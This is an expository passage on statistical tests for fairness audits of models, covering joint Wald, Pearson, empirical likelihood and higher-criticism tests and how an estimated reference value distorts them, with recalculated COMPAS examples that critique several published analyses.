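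*Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular* (Dufour, Renault and Zinde-Walsh, 2013) shows that with matrices of this kind, the usual chi-squared threshold can reject too often or too rarely. A generalised inverse works if the estimated rank converges to the true rank as the sample grows. Some methods ensure this by setting small values to zero, but Dufour and colleagues object that the cut-off is arbitrary. A fairness auditor can usually avoid the problem by counting the intersections that contain people. For five yes-or-no attributes, Yang and colleagues' formulas give 32 full intersections and 243 groups in total, including groups defined by only some of the attributes and the group of everyone. At most 32 of the 243 group averages are free to vary. The 83 COMPAS groups likewise have at most 36 free averages, and fewer if some intersections are empty.

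### Equal averages and equal distributions

All the versions so far concern averages. A stronger null requires the metric's whole distribution to be the same in every group. Suppose users rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. In one group, every answer gets a 3. In a second group, half the answers get a 1 and half get a 5. Both averages are 3, so the null of equal averages holds, but the stronger null fails because the chatbot is much less consistent for the second group.

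*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) calls these the weak and strong nulls. In its example, two normal distributions with the same mean but different variances satisfy the weak null and violate the strong one. For a single metric that takes only the values 0 and 1, such as accuracy, the two nulls are equivalent because the share of ones determines the whole distribution. They differ for ratings, waiting times or prediction errors in dollars.

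The distinction matters because some tests, including the simplest permutation tests, which shuffle people's group labels, are valid only for the strong null. These tests may reject because the groups differ in spread, even when their averages are equal. DiCiccio and colleagues also consider a version of the null in which everything the model observes about people, along with their outcomes, has the same distribution in both groups. The model would be fair in that case, but few real populations meet the condition. Two groups that differ in age violate it even if the model works equally well for both.

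An auditor who cares about more than the average can often choose a better metric and keep the weak null. In the chatbot example, setting M to 1 when the rating is 1 and to 0 otherwise turns the hidden difference into a gap of 50 percentage points.

### The objection to exact equality

Two groups are unlikely to have exactly the same average on any metric. If the null hypothesis of equal averages is already false, rejecting it mainly shows that the sample was large enough to detect the difference. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80.0% for one group and 80.5% for another. A test at the 5% level detects the difference about 6% of the time with 1,000 people in each group, 80% of the time with 100,000, and practically always with a million. DiCiccio and colleagues acknowledge that with data on that scale, the issue is often whether a difference matters in practice.

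The objection gets stronger as the number of groups grows, because the null requires all of them to be equal at once. Cherian and Candès write that finding some disparity across many groups and metrics is "hardly surprising". They consider it uninteresting for a court assessing COMPAS to learn that a disparity exists, but important to learn where the severe ones are. They therefore flag a group only when there is evidence that its false positive rate is more than five percentage points above average. Tests with such a tolerance replace exact equality with a range of acceptable disparities.

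These are good reasons not to treat a rejection as proof of a serious problem. But the test is still useful as a screen, because it checks whether the data can distinguish the observed pattern from chance, and an auditor can use it without believing that the null is exactly true. Even if New York's 14 selection rates aren't identical, the joint p-value of 0.26 means that the data don't support a ranking of the groups.

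Many audits are also far too small to detect trivial differences. If each of the 24 COMPAS intersections outside the Black and White categories had 44 people, their average size, a joint test would have an 80% chance of rejecting only if the groups' true accuracies typically differed from their average by about seven percentage points. Half-point differences would almost never cause that test to reject.

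## Building a joint test and seeing what it detects

A test on a single group divides the estimated disparity by its standard error. A joint test squares this ratio for every group and adds the squares, with an adjustment when the estimates are correlated. Without the squaring, shortfalls in some groups would cancel gains in others.

### The Wald statistic

The chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom is, by definition, the distribution of the sum of K squared, independent standard normal variables. If a group is fairly large and has no disparity, its test statistic z is approximately standard normal, so z² approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The 5% threshold for that distribution is 3.84, or 1.96², so squaring doesn't change the result of a two-sided test on one group. For K disjoint groups and a fixed reference value, the statistics are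 independent, and

W = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_K²

approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom when the null is true. It then averages K, with a standard deviation of √(2K).

The COMPAS accuracies give z = −1.49 for Black defendants, 2.10 for White defendants and 1.40 for all others when the reference value is 65%. The squares are 2.21, 4.41 and 1.95, which add up to about 8.6. This exceeds 7.81, the 5% threshold for three degrees of freedom, and gives the p-value of 0.036 shown in the earlier table.

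Correlated estimates need the general form of the Wald statistic,

W = d̂ᵀ V̂⁻¹ d̂

Here d̂ is the column of estimated disparities, d̂ᵀ is the same list written as a row, and V̂ is their estimated covariance matrix, with the squared standard errors on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. If all the covariances are zero, the formula reduces to the sum of squares above.

The inverse matrix removes the correlations. Any invertible covariance matrix V equals LLᵀ for some triangular matrix L. Multiplying d̂ by L⁻¹ gives K uncorrelated quantities with variance 1, each a weighted sum of the original disparities. W is the sum of their squares. In large samples these quantities are also approximately normal, so W approximately follows the same chi-squared distribution as before.

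### Groups that share people

Suppose an audit covers 400 women and 400 people under 25, and 200 young women belong to both groups. If the metric varies equally among all these people, the correlation between two groups' averages is the number of shared members divided by the square root of the product of the group sizes. Here it is 200/√(400 × 400) = 0.5. For two groups with correlation ρ, the Wald statistic is

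W = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both groups have z = −2, then W = 5.3 and p = 0.07. An auditor who ignored the overlap would get W = 8 and p = 0.02 by counting the young women's poor results twice. If women have z = −2 and people under 25 have z = +2, then W = 16 and p = 0.0003, because two groups that share half their members rarely differ this much by chance.

A shared reference value also creates correlations. If White defendants are the reference group, an unlucky sample of White defendants shifts every other group's disparity in the same direction. For disjoint groups that the auditor compares with each other, the matrix formula simplifies to

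W = Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² / SEₖ²

where Yₖ is the observed result of group k, and Ȳ is an average that weights each group by 1/SEₖ². This gives 8.03 for the COMPAS accuracies, with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.018.

Like the single-group test, the Wald statistic fails if a model gets every case right in even one group. For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues replace their Wald test with a Bayesian test that simulates plausible values of the true rates.

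### Pearson's test

For accuracy and other metrics that take only the values 0 and 1, an auditor can test disjoint groups with the chi-squared test that Karl Pearson published in 1900. The test compares the observed counts with the counts one would expect if every group had the overall accuracy, which is 65.4% for COMPAS:

| Group | Correct | Expected correct | Incorrect | Expected incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
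| Black defendants | 2,359 | 2,416.2 | 1,337 | 1,279.8 |
| White defendants | 1,644 | 1,604.3 | 810 | 849.7 |
| All other defendants | 713 | 695.6 | 351 | 368.4 |

Pearson's statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the six cells. The result is 8.01, almost the same as the Wald statistic.

The two are so close because they differ only in their standard errors. In each row, the correct and incorrect counts miss their expected values by the same amount in opposite directions. Combining the two cells gives

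X² = Σ nₖ(Yₖ − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where nₖ is the group's size and p̄ is the overall accuracy. Each term is a squared deviation divided by a squared standard error, as in the Wald statistic. The standard error comes from the overall accuracy, though, while the Wald statistic uses each group's own. Pooling makes sense here because the null says that all the groups have the same accuracy. It also means that a group with no errors doesn't break the formula, as long as the model makes errors in other groups.

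### Why the test needs counts

Both statistics depend on the number of people as well as the percentages. Doubling every count in the COMPAS table would leave the accuracies unchanged but double Pearson's statistic from 8.0 to 16.0. If an auditor instead enters the percentages 63.8, 67.0 and 67.0 as counts out of 100, the statistic drops to 0.3 and the p-value rises to 0.86.

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* makes a subtler mistake of this kind when it tests calibration, defined here as Black and White people with the same predicted probability reoffending at the same rate. The study sorts people into ten bins by predicted probability. In each bin, it multiplies the share of Black people with a good outcome by the number of White people. It then compares the product with the actual number of White people who had a good outcome,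 as though that number were a fixed target with no sampling error. The calculation doesn't account for how many Black people the share is based on.

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 White people in a bin have a good outcome, as do 73% of the Black people. The study's formula adds (730 − 700)²/700 = 1.3 to the statistic whether the bin contains 100 Black people or 100,000. Pearson's formula would add 0.4 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

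Some of the study's other tests have a similar problem. It reports a test statistic of 31.8 for a gap of 2.3 percentage points between White and Black people in how often one model made favourable predictions. With the 10,949 White people and 14,801 Black people in its tables, the statistic would be about 4. That gap would still be significant, but the smallest gaps the study reports as significant might not be.

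### Empirical likelihood

The statistician Art Owen introduced empirical likelihood in 1988. It measures how much an auditor would have to reweight the test cases to make every disparity disappear. Tang and colleagues begin with one moment equation for each group:

E[(M − θ) · 1ₖ] = 0

The symbol 1ₖ equals 1 for members of group k and 0 for everyone else, so the equation holds exactly when the group's true average equals θ. For each test case i, let gᵢ be the list of values of (M − θ) · 1ₖ, with one entry per group. A Black woman under 25 can have non-zero entries for Black people, women and several other groups, which is how the method allows for overlapping groups.

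Each of the n cases starts with weight 1/n. The auditor then looks for weights pᵢ that are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy Σ pᵢgᵢ = 0, so that no group has a disparity in the reweighted data. If several sets of weights do this, the auditor picks the one that maximises the product of all the npᵢ, which is 1 when the weights are equal and smaller otherwise. The test statistic ℓ is −2 times the logarithm of this maximum. It is zero if the original data show no disparity, and it grows as the weights become more uneven.

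The best weights have the form

pᵢ = 1 / (n(1 + λᵀgᵢ))

where λ is a list of multipliers, one per group, that solves

Σ gᵢ / (1 + λᵀgᵢ) = 0

A computer usually has to find λ by trial and improvement. The statistic is then ℓ = 2 Σ log(1 + λᵀgᵢ).

In the earlier single-group example, the model was right in 80 of 100 cases and the reference value was 85%. Each correct case has g = 0.15 and each incorrect case has g = −0.85. The solution is λ = −0.392, which raises the weight of a correct case from 0.01 to 0.010625 and lowers that of an incorrect case to 0.0075. The reweighted accuracy is 80 × 0.010625 = 85%, the value under the null. The statistic is 1.81 and the p-value is 0.18, compared with 1.56 and 0.21 for the Wald test.

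For a metric that takes only the values 0 and 1, the empirical likelihood test is the same as the standard likelihood-ratio test for a proportion. Empirical likelihood is more useful for metrics such as squared prediction error, because the auditor doesn't have to assume a shape for their distribution. It also gives more sensible confidence intervals than the Wald method near the limits of a metric. If a model is right in 98 of 100 cases, the Wald interval runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%. The empirical likelihood interval can't go above 100%, because it is based on reweighting the observed cases.

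Tang and colleagues' chi-squared limit for ℓ requires an invertible covariance matrix, independent cases, a bounded metric that varies within every group, and groups whose share of the population doesn't shrink to zero. When θ is known, the result is essentially an application of a theorem Owen published in 1990. *Extending the Scope of Empirical Likelihood* (Hjort, McKeague and Van Keilegom, 2009) restates that theorem and shows that the limit can differ when θ is estimated.

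The proof also explains the method's relation to the Wald test. With many cases and a true null, the multipliers are small, and expanding the logarithm gives

ℓ ≈ n ḡᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ ḡ

where ḡ is the average of the gᵢ and Σ̂ estimates their covariance matrix. The entry of that matrix for two groups depends only on the cases that belong to both, so it is zero for disjoint groups. Each entry of ḡ is a group's estimated disparity multiplied by its share of the cases, so this has the same form as the Wald statistic. In large samples the two tests therefore tend to detect the same disparities.

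Solving for the multipliers takes longer as the number of groups grows, so Tang and colleagues also use a Euclidean version. It uses the weights that minimise Σ(npᵢ − 1)², and the minimum has an explicit formula, n ḡᵀ S⁻¹ ḡ, where S is the sample covariance matrix of the gᵢ. This is a Wald-type statistic, and for the group of 100 it exactly equals the Wald statistic of 1.56. The derivation in the paper's supplement is the one to use when programming it, because the definition in the main text omits a factor of n², which would make the statistic 10,000 times too small for 100 cases.

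The Euclidean version is much faster. In a simulation with ten groups and 4,000 cases, it took about two seconds, compared with 28 minutes for empirical likelihood and 50 minutes for the bootstrap. With 400 cases, empirical likelihood was slower than the bootstrap.

Empirical likelihood has its own problem with groups in which every case is correct. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right and the reference value is 85%, no positive weights on those cases can give an accuracy of 85%, so the statistic is infinite and the p-value is zero. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 85% would get all 20 right 3.9% of the time. Hjort and colleagues' theorem requires the probability of such samples to approach zero.

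### Two audits of ten groups

All these statistics add up squares, so they are more sensitive to some patterns of disparity than to others. Two audits, each with ten disjoint groups of 400 people, can illustrate this.

In the first audit, the model is right for 77% of the people in five groups and 83% in the other five. At the overall accuracy of 80%, each group's standard error is 2 points, so every group is 1.5 standard errors from 80% and none differs significantly from it (p = 0.13). Comparing each group with the other nine gives z = ±1.58, which isn't significant either. But each group adds 1.5² = 2.25 to Pearson's statistic, for a total of 22.5. With nine degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.007. (If the 80% were a fixed standard, there would be ten degrees of freedom and p would be 0.013.)

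In the second audit, accuracy is 73% in one group and 80% in the other nine. Pearson's statistic is 10.7 and p is about 0.29, so the joint test does not detect the difference. But a direct comparison of the low group with the other nine gives z = 3.3 and p = 0.001. Multiplying this p-value by ten, to allow for the auditor having ten groups to choose from, still gives only 0.01.

The square of that z is also 10.7, because all the variation in the second audit comes from the gap between one group and the rest. The tests lead to different conclusions because the direct comparison has one degree of freedom and the joint test has nine. The extra eight come from comparisons among the nine equal groups, which provide no evidence of disparity.

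The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of groups, K, also provides a joint test. The auditor rejects the null of no disparity if the smallest p-value is at most 5%/K. The probability of at least one false rejection can't exceed the sum of the K separate probabilities. The test's size is therefore at most 5% however the groups overlap, provided the separate p-values are valid, as Lin (2025) explains in *STATS 300C*. The test is often called the maximum test because it uses only the largest |z|.

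Tests that sum the evidence across groups are better at detecting disparities spread over many groups, while tests that take the maximum are better at detecting one or a few large ones. An auditor who has only p-values can sum the evidence with Fisher's method, which compares −2 Σ log pₖ to a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom and requires the p-values to be independent. For the first audit, with 80% as a fixed standard, it gives 40.3 on 20 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.005).

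### Noncentrality

The power of a sum-of-squares test depends on the noncentrality parameter, which is the Wald statistic with the true disparities d and the true covariance matrix V in place of their estimates:

δ = dᵀ V⁻¹ d

When there are disparities, W approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter δ. Its average is ν + δ and its standard deviation is √(2ν + 4δ). For disjoint groups that the auditor compares with each other, δ is approximately Σ nₖ(μₖ − μ̄)² / (μ̄(1 − μ̄)).

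Doubling the number of people in every group doubles δ, and halving every disparity divides it by four. For a given δ and number of degrees of freedom, the test has the same power whether one group or all of them contribute to δ. With more degrees of freedom, the test needs a larger δ to reach the same power. To reject 80% of the time at the 5% level, it needs a δ of about 7.8 with one degree of freedom, 15.7 with nine and 40 with 99.

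*STAT 689* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives an approximation for the power of a 5% test on many independent groups with a fixed reference value:

power ≈ 1 − Φ( (1.645 − t) / √(1 + t/√(K/8)) ), where t = δ/√(2K)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The ratio t measures the signal relative to the random variation in the sum. δ must therefore grow in proportion to √K to keep the power roughly constant.

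With ten groups of 400, the choice of test matters less than it might seem from the two audits. If the true accuracy were 77% in five groups and 83% in the other five, Pearson's test would reject about 94% of the time and the maximum test about 70%. The maximum test would reject that often because, in most samples, chance would push at least one group past its stricter cut-off. If the true accuracy were 73% in one group and 80% in the others, Pearson's test would reject about 60% of the time and the maximum test about 70%.

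The difference is larger with 100 groups. The next table shows how large a disparity must be for each test to reject 80% of the time. It assumes each group has 400 people and a standard error of 2 points.

| True pattern | Test | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the groups above average, half below by the same amount | Sum of squares | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| | Maximum | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
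| One group below all the others | Sum of squares | 8.3 points | 12.8 points |
| | Maximum | 7.6 points | 8.6 points |

Adding groups increases the power of the sum-of-squares test when each new group has its own disparity, because the evidence grows faster than the noise. When only one group differs, each extra group adds only noise. The maximum test loses much less power in that case because its cut-off rises slowly, from 2.81 standard errors for ten groups to 3.48 for 100.

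### Dense and sparse disparities

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, study testing as the number of groups grows without limit. In their simplest model, each of p groups has an independent estimate with a standard error of 1. If only one group has a nonzero disparity, the sum-of-squares test detects it reliably when it is on the order of p^(1/4) standard errors, while the maximum test requires about √(2 log p). For the 2,592 intersections that Himmelreich and colleagues counted, these thresholds are 7.1 and 4.0 standard errors.

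The best test depends on how many of the p groups differ. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that the sum of squares is essentially optimal when the disparities are dense, meaning that at least √p groups differ. If no more than p^(1/4) differ, the maximum test is optimal. With 2,592 groups, these thresholds are about 51 and 7.

Between these boundaries, another test can detect some disparities that are too weak for the maximum test and too few for the sum of squares. In such cases, the largest observed deviation usually belongs to a group with no true disparity, because the many unaffected groups have more chances to produce an extreme result. An auditor could therefore correctly conclude that a model treats some groups differently but mistakenly blame the group with the worst result.

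The test that works in this range is higher criticism, which the statistician John Tukey mentioned in his 1976 class notes. It compares the number of groups that are significant at a given level with the number expected by chance. At the 5% level, 100 independent groups with no disparities would give five significant results on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If 12 are significant, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations. Higher criticism repeats this calculation at many levels and takes the largest excess, so the auditor needs a threshold that accounts for checking many levels. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, show that it succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does, and the auditor doesn't need to know how many groups differ or by how much.

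Simulations with a million hypotheses, reported in Lin's notes from a course Candès taught, show the same contrast as the two audits. When four means were 5.45 standard errors from zero, the maximum test detected the signal about 94% of the time and the sum-of-squares test about 6%. When 2,400 means were 1.1 standard errors from zero, the maximum test detected it about 6% of the time and the sum-of-squares test about 66%.

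Results that hold as the number of groups grows without limit can mislead an auditor who has 100. *STAT 689* gives an example in which p^(3/8) of p groups each have a disparity of 1.1√(2 log p) standard errors, and it concludes that the sum of squares is powerless, which is true in the limit. With 100 groups, though, about six have disparities of 3.3 standard errors each, and the notes' formula gives the sum of squares a power of about 98%. The ratio t in that formula doesn't fall below 1 until there are about 10¹⁴ groups.

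Auditors rarely know in advance whether disparities will be dense or sparse. Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest covering both cases by running the sum of squares and higher criticism together with a Bonferroni correction. With only ten groups, an auditor can do the same with the sum of squares and the maximum test, giving each a level of 2.5%. This combination rejects the null in both ten-group audits, through the sum of squares in the first (p = 0.007) and the maximum in the second (p = 0.01 after multiplying by ten). The drawback is that each test has a somewhat higher threshold. For the sum of squares, it rises from 16.9 to 19.0. The auditor has to commit to the combination before seeing the results, because running both tests at 5% and reporting whichever rejects would raise the rate of false alarms.

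## When the reference value is itself estimated

An auditor who compares groups with a fixed standard, such as 85% accuracy, knows the reference value exactly, but one who compares them with the overall average or with White defendants has to estimate it, usually from the same test cases. That estimate has sampling error. The Wald statistic accounts for this error through the covariances between the estimated disparities. The empirical likelihood statistic, which measures how far the cases must be reweighted to remove every disparity, treats the reference value as known. If an auditor uses an estimate without correcting for its error, the test can reject far too often or too rarely, however many cases there are.

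### Why more data doesn't help

The error in the estimated reference value θ̂ still matters with a larger test set, because it shrinks at the same rate as the error in the groups' averages.

The moment equation for group k involves the sum of (M − θ) over the group's members. Dividing the sum by √n keeps its random variation at a constant size as the number of cases n grows. Replacing θ with θ̂ then gives

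(1/√n) Σ (Mᵢ − θ̂) · 1ₖ = (1/√n) Σ (Mᵢ − θ) · 1ₖ − √n (θ̂ − θ) · πₖ

where πₖ is the group's share of the cases. The first term on the right is the group's ordinary sampling error. The second is a shift, equal to the error in the reference value times the group's share, on the same scale.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% for everyone, a group makes up 30% of the cases, and the reference value is the overall average. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of θ̂ is 0.4 percentage points, so the shift has a typical size of 100 × 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.12. The group's own sampling error has a typical size of √(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.22. With a million cases, the standard error of θ̂ falls to 0.04 points, but √n rises from 100 to 1,000, so the typical shift is still 0.12. The typical sampling error is also still 0.22.

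### The weighted chi-squared limit

Hjort and colleagues work out how the empirical likelihood statistic behaves in this situation. Their Theorem 2.1 uses two matrices. V₁ is the covariance matrix of the shifted sums, which describes how much they actually vary from sample to sample. V₂ is the limit of the average of ĝᵢĝᵢᵀ, where ĝᵢ is the list of values of (Mᵢ − θ̂) · 1ₖ for case i. The empirical likelihood statistic implicitly uses V₂ as its measure of how large the sums should be by chance.

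The theorem needs the shifted sums to be approximately normal, the average of ĝᵢĝᵢᵀ to settle down to V₂, and no single case to dominate. It also assumes that suitable weights exist with probability approaching 1, although Peng and Schick (2013), in *Empirical likelihood approach to goodness of fit testing*, showed that this follows from the other conditions. When the sums have mean zero, as they do under the null, the statistic then approaches

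r₁Z₁² + r₂Z₂² + … + r_K Z_K²

where the Z's are independent standard normal variables and the weights r₁, …, r_K are the eigenvalues of V₂⁻¹V₁. Each weight is the ratio of the actual variance to the assumed variance for one combination of the groups' sums. If every weight is 1, the limit is the usual chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom.

The two matrices differ because the error in θ̂ is the same for every case. It shifts every value of M − θ̂ by the same small amount, which has no effect on V₂ in the limit. But these shifts add up in the sum and change V₁.

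Hjort and colleagues explain that plugging in an estimate leaves V₁ unchanged if the average of the moment equation barely responds to small errors in that estimate. In a fairness audit, the average shifts by the full error, since overestimating the reference value by one point lowers every group's disparity by one point. In one of their examples, they test a value for the average height of a probability density, using the same data to estimate the density. The limit is 4Z² instead of the usual Z², so a nominal 5% test would reject a true value 33% of the time.

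Chang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *High-dimensional empirical likelihood inference*, treat the weighted sum as the usual result of plugging in an estimate whose error shrinks like 1/√n. They add that if the error shrinks more slowly, the statistic generally grows without limit even when the null is true.

### A theorem that keeps the plain chi-squared

Tang and colleagues reach a different conclusion in their work on fairness auditing. According to their Theorem 2, the statistic still approaches the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group when θ̂ replaces θ. They require only that θ̂ behave like an average in large samples, and they note that the overall average of the metric meets this condition.

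The mistake is in a step of the proof, in Lemma B.8 of the supplement. To show that the shift disappears, Tang and colleagues take an arbitrary weighted combination of the groups' shifts, with weights lⱼ, and calculate its variance. They treat θ̂ − θ as a constant in this calculation and get

(θ̂ − θ)² Σ lⱼ² πⱼ(1 − πⱼ)

which does approach zero. But a small variance only means that a quantity stays close to its average. Here the average is √n (θ − θ̂) Σ lⱼπⱼ, which keeps a constant typical size. What the calculation establishes is that the number of people in each group is close to its expected value, which was never in doubt.

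A simple case confirms that the theorem can't be right. If two groups cover everyone and the reference value is the overall average, one group's disparity determines the other's, so the statistic can't have two degrees of freedom. The simulations in the paper's main text didn't reveal the problem because they all used a known reference value of zero.

In a later paper on testing whether disparities exceed a tolerance, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), three of the same researchers, Tang, Xie and Zhu, instead assume that the error in θ̂ is of smaller order than 1/√n. The chi-squared limit is correct under that condition, but an average over a fixed share of the audit data doesn't satisfy it.

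A reference value estimated from a separate, much larger dataset can be treated as nearly exact. If the metric varies equally in both datasets, a nominal 5% test of one group has a false positive rate of 6.2% when the reference dataset is ten times as large as the group, and 5.1% when it is 100 times as large. A company could estimate the reference value from its full production logs and audit a small labelled sample against it. The paper's COMPAS analysis, however, estimates the reference value from White defendants in the same file.

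### Too few rejections or too many

The weights have simple formulas when the groups are disjoint and the metric has the same variance in each. For accuracy, the variances are equal under the null hypothesis because every group has the same accuracy p, and so the same variance p(1 − p).

First suppose that the groups cover everyone and the reference value is the overall average. Let π be the column vector of group shares and σ² the variance of the metric. Then V₂ is diagonal with entries σ²πₖ, and V₁ = V₂ − σ²ππᵀ. The eigenvalues of V₂⁻¹V₁ are 1, repeated K − 1 times, and 0, so the limiting distribution is chi-squared with K − 1 degrees of freedom. An auditor who uses the threshold for K degrees of freedom will reject too rarely.

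If the groups cover only part of the population, the last weight is the share of the population outside them. In a separate test of a single group, the only weight is 1 − πₖ. For a group that makes up 1% of the cases, this weight is 0.99 and has almost no effect on the test. For a group that makes up half of the cases, it is 0.5, which reduces the size of a nominal 5% test to 0.6%.

Now suppose that the reference value is the average of a separate reference group. All the weights but one are again 1, and the last is

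1 + (people in the audited groups) / (people in the reference group)

With one audited group as large as the reference group, the weight is 2 because the difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of either one. The next table gives the resulting sizes of a nominal 5% test when all groups are equally large.

| Number of groups, including any reference group | Size with the overall average as reference | Size with one group as reference |
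|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 38% |

When the reference value is the overall average, the problem fades as the number of groups grows, because losing one degree of freedom matters less out of ten than out of two. When the reference is a single group, the problem gets worse with more groups, because they are all compared with the same estimate. With nine audited groups, the sampling error in that estimate enters the statistic nine times. These false positive rates are large-sample limits, so collecting more data in the same proportions won't bring them closer to 5%.

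Peng and Schick's work helps explain why the two references have opposite effects. They test whether data come from a given family of distributions, such as the normal, after estimating the family's parameters from the same data. With m constraints and q estimated parameters, the correct threshold has m − q degrees of freedom. They stress that this requires an efficient estimator, one that uses all the available information about the parameters. If all groups have the same accuracy, the overall average is the efficient estimate of it, and estimating it removes exactly one degree of freedom. The average of a reference group uses only that group's data, so it adds noise instead.

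A test that rejects too rarely can hide real disparities. In the COMPAS accuracy comparison, treating the overall average as known would raise the p-value for Black defendants from 0.005 to 0.050, and the joint p-value from 0.018 to 0.045.

### The COMPAS predictive values

The opposite mistake affects a published finding about the metric that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, the share of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend, or positive predictive value. ProPublica's tables give these figures:

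| Group | Rated high-risk | Reoffended | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 2,174 | 1,369 | 63.0% |
| White defendants | 854 | 505 | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 3,317 | 2,035 | 61.4% |

The gap between Black and White defendants is 3.8 percentage points. Tang and colleagues report a 95% empirical likelihood interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points and conclude that the disparity is statistically significant.

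The standard error is 1.04 points for Black defendants and 1.68 for White defendants. We can reproduce the published interval by treating the White rate as exactly 59.1% and using only the standard error for Black defendants. The normal approximation gives an interval from 3.8 − 1.96 × 1.04 = 1.8 points to 5.9 points, and the empirical likelihood version ends at 5.85. The p-value would be about 0.0002.

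The standard error of the gap is √(1.04² + 1.68²) = 1.98 points, which gives an interval from just below zero to about 7.7 points and a p-value of about 0.05. These corrected figures are recalculated from ProPublica's counts and appear in neither paper.

The omission matters so much here because the reference group, the 854 White defendants, is the smaller of the two and contributes most of the uncertainty about the gap. The weight, which is the ratio of the gap's true variance to the variance the method assumes, is 3.6, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true gap only about 70% of the time.

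Both papers also describe their sample as 2,174 Black and White defendants with high-risk scores. In ProPublica's table, 2,174 is the number of Black defendants alone, and the total for both groups is 3,028. The stated sample size therefore omits the White defendants, who are the reference group and whose sampling error is also missing from the interval.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* reports a one-sided 90% lower bound of 2.51 points on the same gap. Again, this treats the White rate as known (3.84 − 1.28 × 1.04 = 2.51). Accounting for the error in that rate lowers the bound to about 1.3 points. The paper concludes that the gap exceeds a tolerance of one point at both the 90% and 95% levels. The corrected bound supports this at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, where it is about 0.6 points.

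The paper calls its lower bound of 2.51 points a stronger certificate than the 90% lower bound of 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès obtained with the bootstrap. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, because Cherian and Candès used a different subset of 2,525 defendants and their method also accounts for the error in the White rate. A higher lower bound is an improvement only if it falls below the true value at least as often as its confidence level requires.

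Tang and colleagues also compare the White rate with the rate for all 3,317 high-risk defendants and conclude that the White rate is lower. The difference is 2.2 points. If the White rate were known, p would be about 0.009. But the White rate is an estimate, and White defendants are about a quarter of the larger group. A test that accounts for both gives a p of about 0.12.

The papers also compare smaller groups, such as Black men under 25, with the White rate, so the same applies to those results. An error in the estimated White rate shifts all of these disparities together. If the true White rate were one standard error higher than the estimate, every disparity would be 1.7 points lower. Several intervals on the same side of zero are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, because they aren't independent.

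The best estimate of the gap between the predictive values is still 3.8 points, but the evidence for a gap is much weaker than the published interval suggests. A p-value so close to 0.05 is hard to read as support for either side, and none of this shows that the predictive values are equal.

### Using the right covariance

The simplest remedy is to run a Wald test with a covariance matrix of the estimated disparities that includes the error in the reference value. With a separate reference group, this means adding that group's squared standard error to every entry of the matrix. If the reference value is the overall average and the groups cover everyone, the auditor also has to drop one group, because otherwise the matrix has no inverse.

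For other reference values, Cherian and Candès give a general formula for the variance of one group's disparity. Multiplied by the number of people in the group, it is approximately

Var(M | G) + P(G) × [Var(ψ) − 2 Cov(M, ψ | G)]

where P(G) is the group's share of the cases and ψ is each case's contribution to the error in θ̂. The first term is the variance with a known reference value. The second adds the variance of the reference value, and the third subtracts twice its covariance with the group's own average.

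When the reference is the overall average, ψ is M − θ. If every group has variance σ², the formula gives σ²(1 − πₖ), which matches the weight found earlier. When the reference is a separate group, the covariance is zero, so only the extra variance remains.

An auditor can make the same correction within empirical likelihood by replacing each entry (Mᵢ − θ̂) · 1ₖ with

(Mᵢ − θ̂) · 1ₖ − πₖψᵢ

The extra term averages to zero, so it doesn't change the estimated disparity. It makes the variation between cases reflect the error in θ̂, so V₂ matches V₁. Chang and colleagues credit Bravo and colleagues (2019) with showing that estimated contributions of this kind can restore the chi-squared limit.

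### Estimating the weights

The auditor can also keep the plug-in statistic and change its threshold. The auditor estimates V₁ and V₂, finds the eigenvalues of V̂₂⁻¹V̂₁, and simulates the weighted sum of squared normal variables many times. The 95th percentile of the simulated sums is the new threshold. With a single group, the auditor can simply divide the statistic by its weight instead of simulating. The plug-in statistic for the gap in COMPAS predictive values is 13.4, and dividing it by its weight of 3.6 gives about 3.7 and a p-value of 0.055.

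With many groups, this method has the right size but can have poor power. In the example with nine audited groups and one equally large reference group, one weight is 10 and the other eight are 1. The threshold rises from 16.9 to about 47 to allow for the noisy reference value. The test statistic must exceed this higher threshold even when the disparity is among the nine audited groups and has little to do with the reference. The Wald test with the correct covariance matrix keeps the threshold at 16.9 because it gives less weight to the one noisy combination of results.

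### Resampling the reference value too

The bootstrap avoids the algebra. In Cherian and Candès's version, the auditor draws a new sample from all the test cases, recalculates both the group averages and the reference value, and records how far each disparity has moved from its original estimate. If the auditor instead keeps the reference value fixed across resamples, the bootstrap leaves out the same error as the plug-in test.

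Cherian and Candès also offer a way to scale their bounds with the variance formula above, but advise against it in most cases because estimating the variance can make the bounds less reliable in small samples. The unscaled bounds already account for the error in the reference value, since each resample produces a new θ̂.

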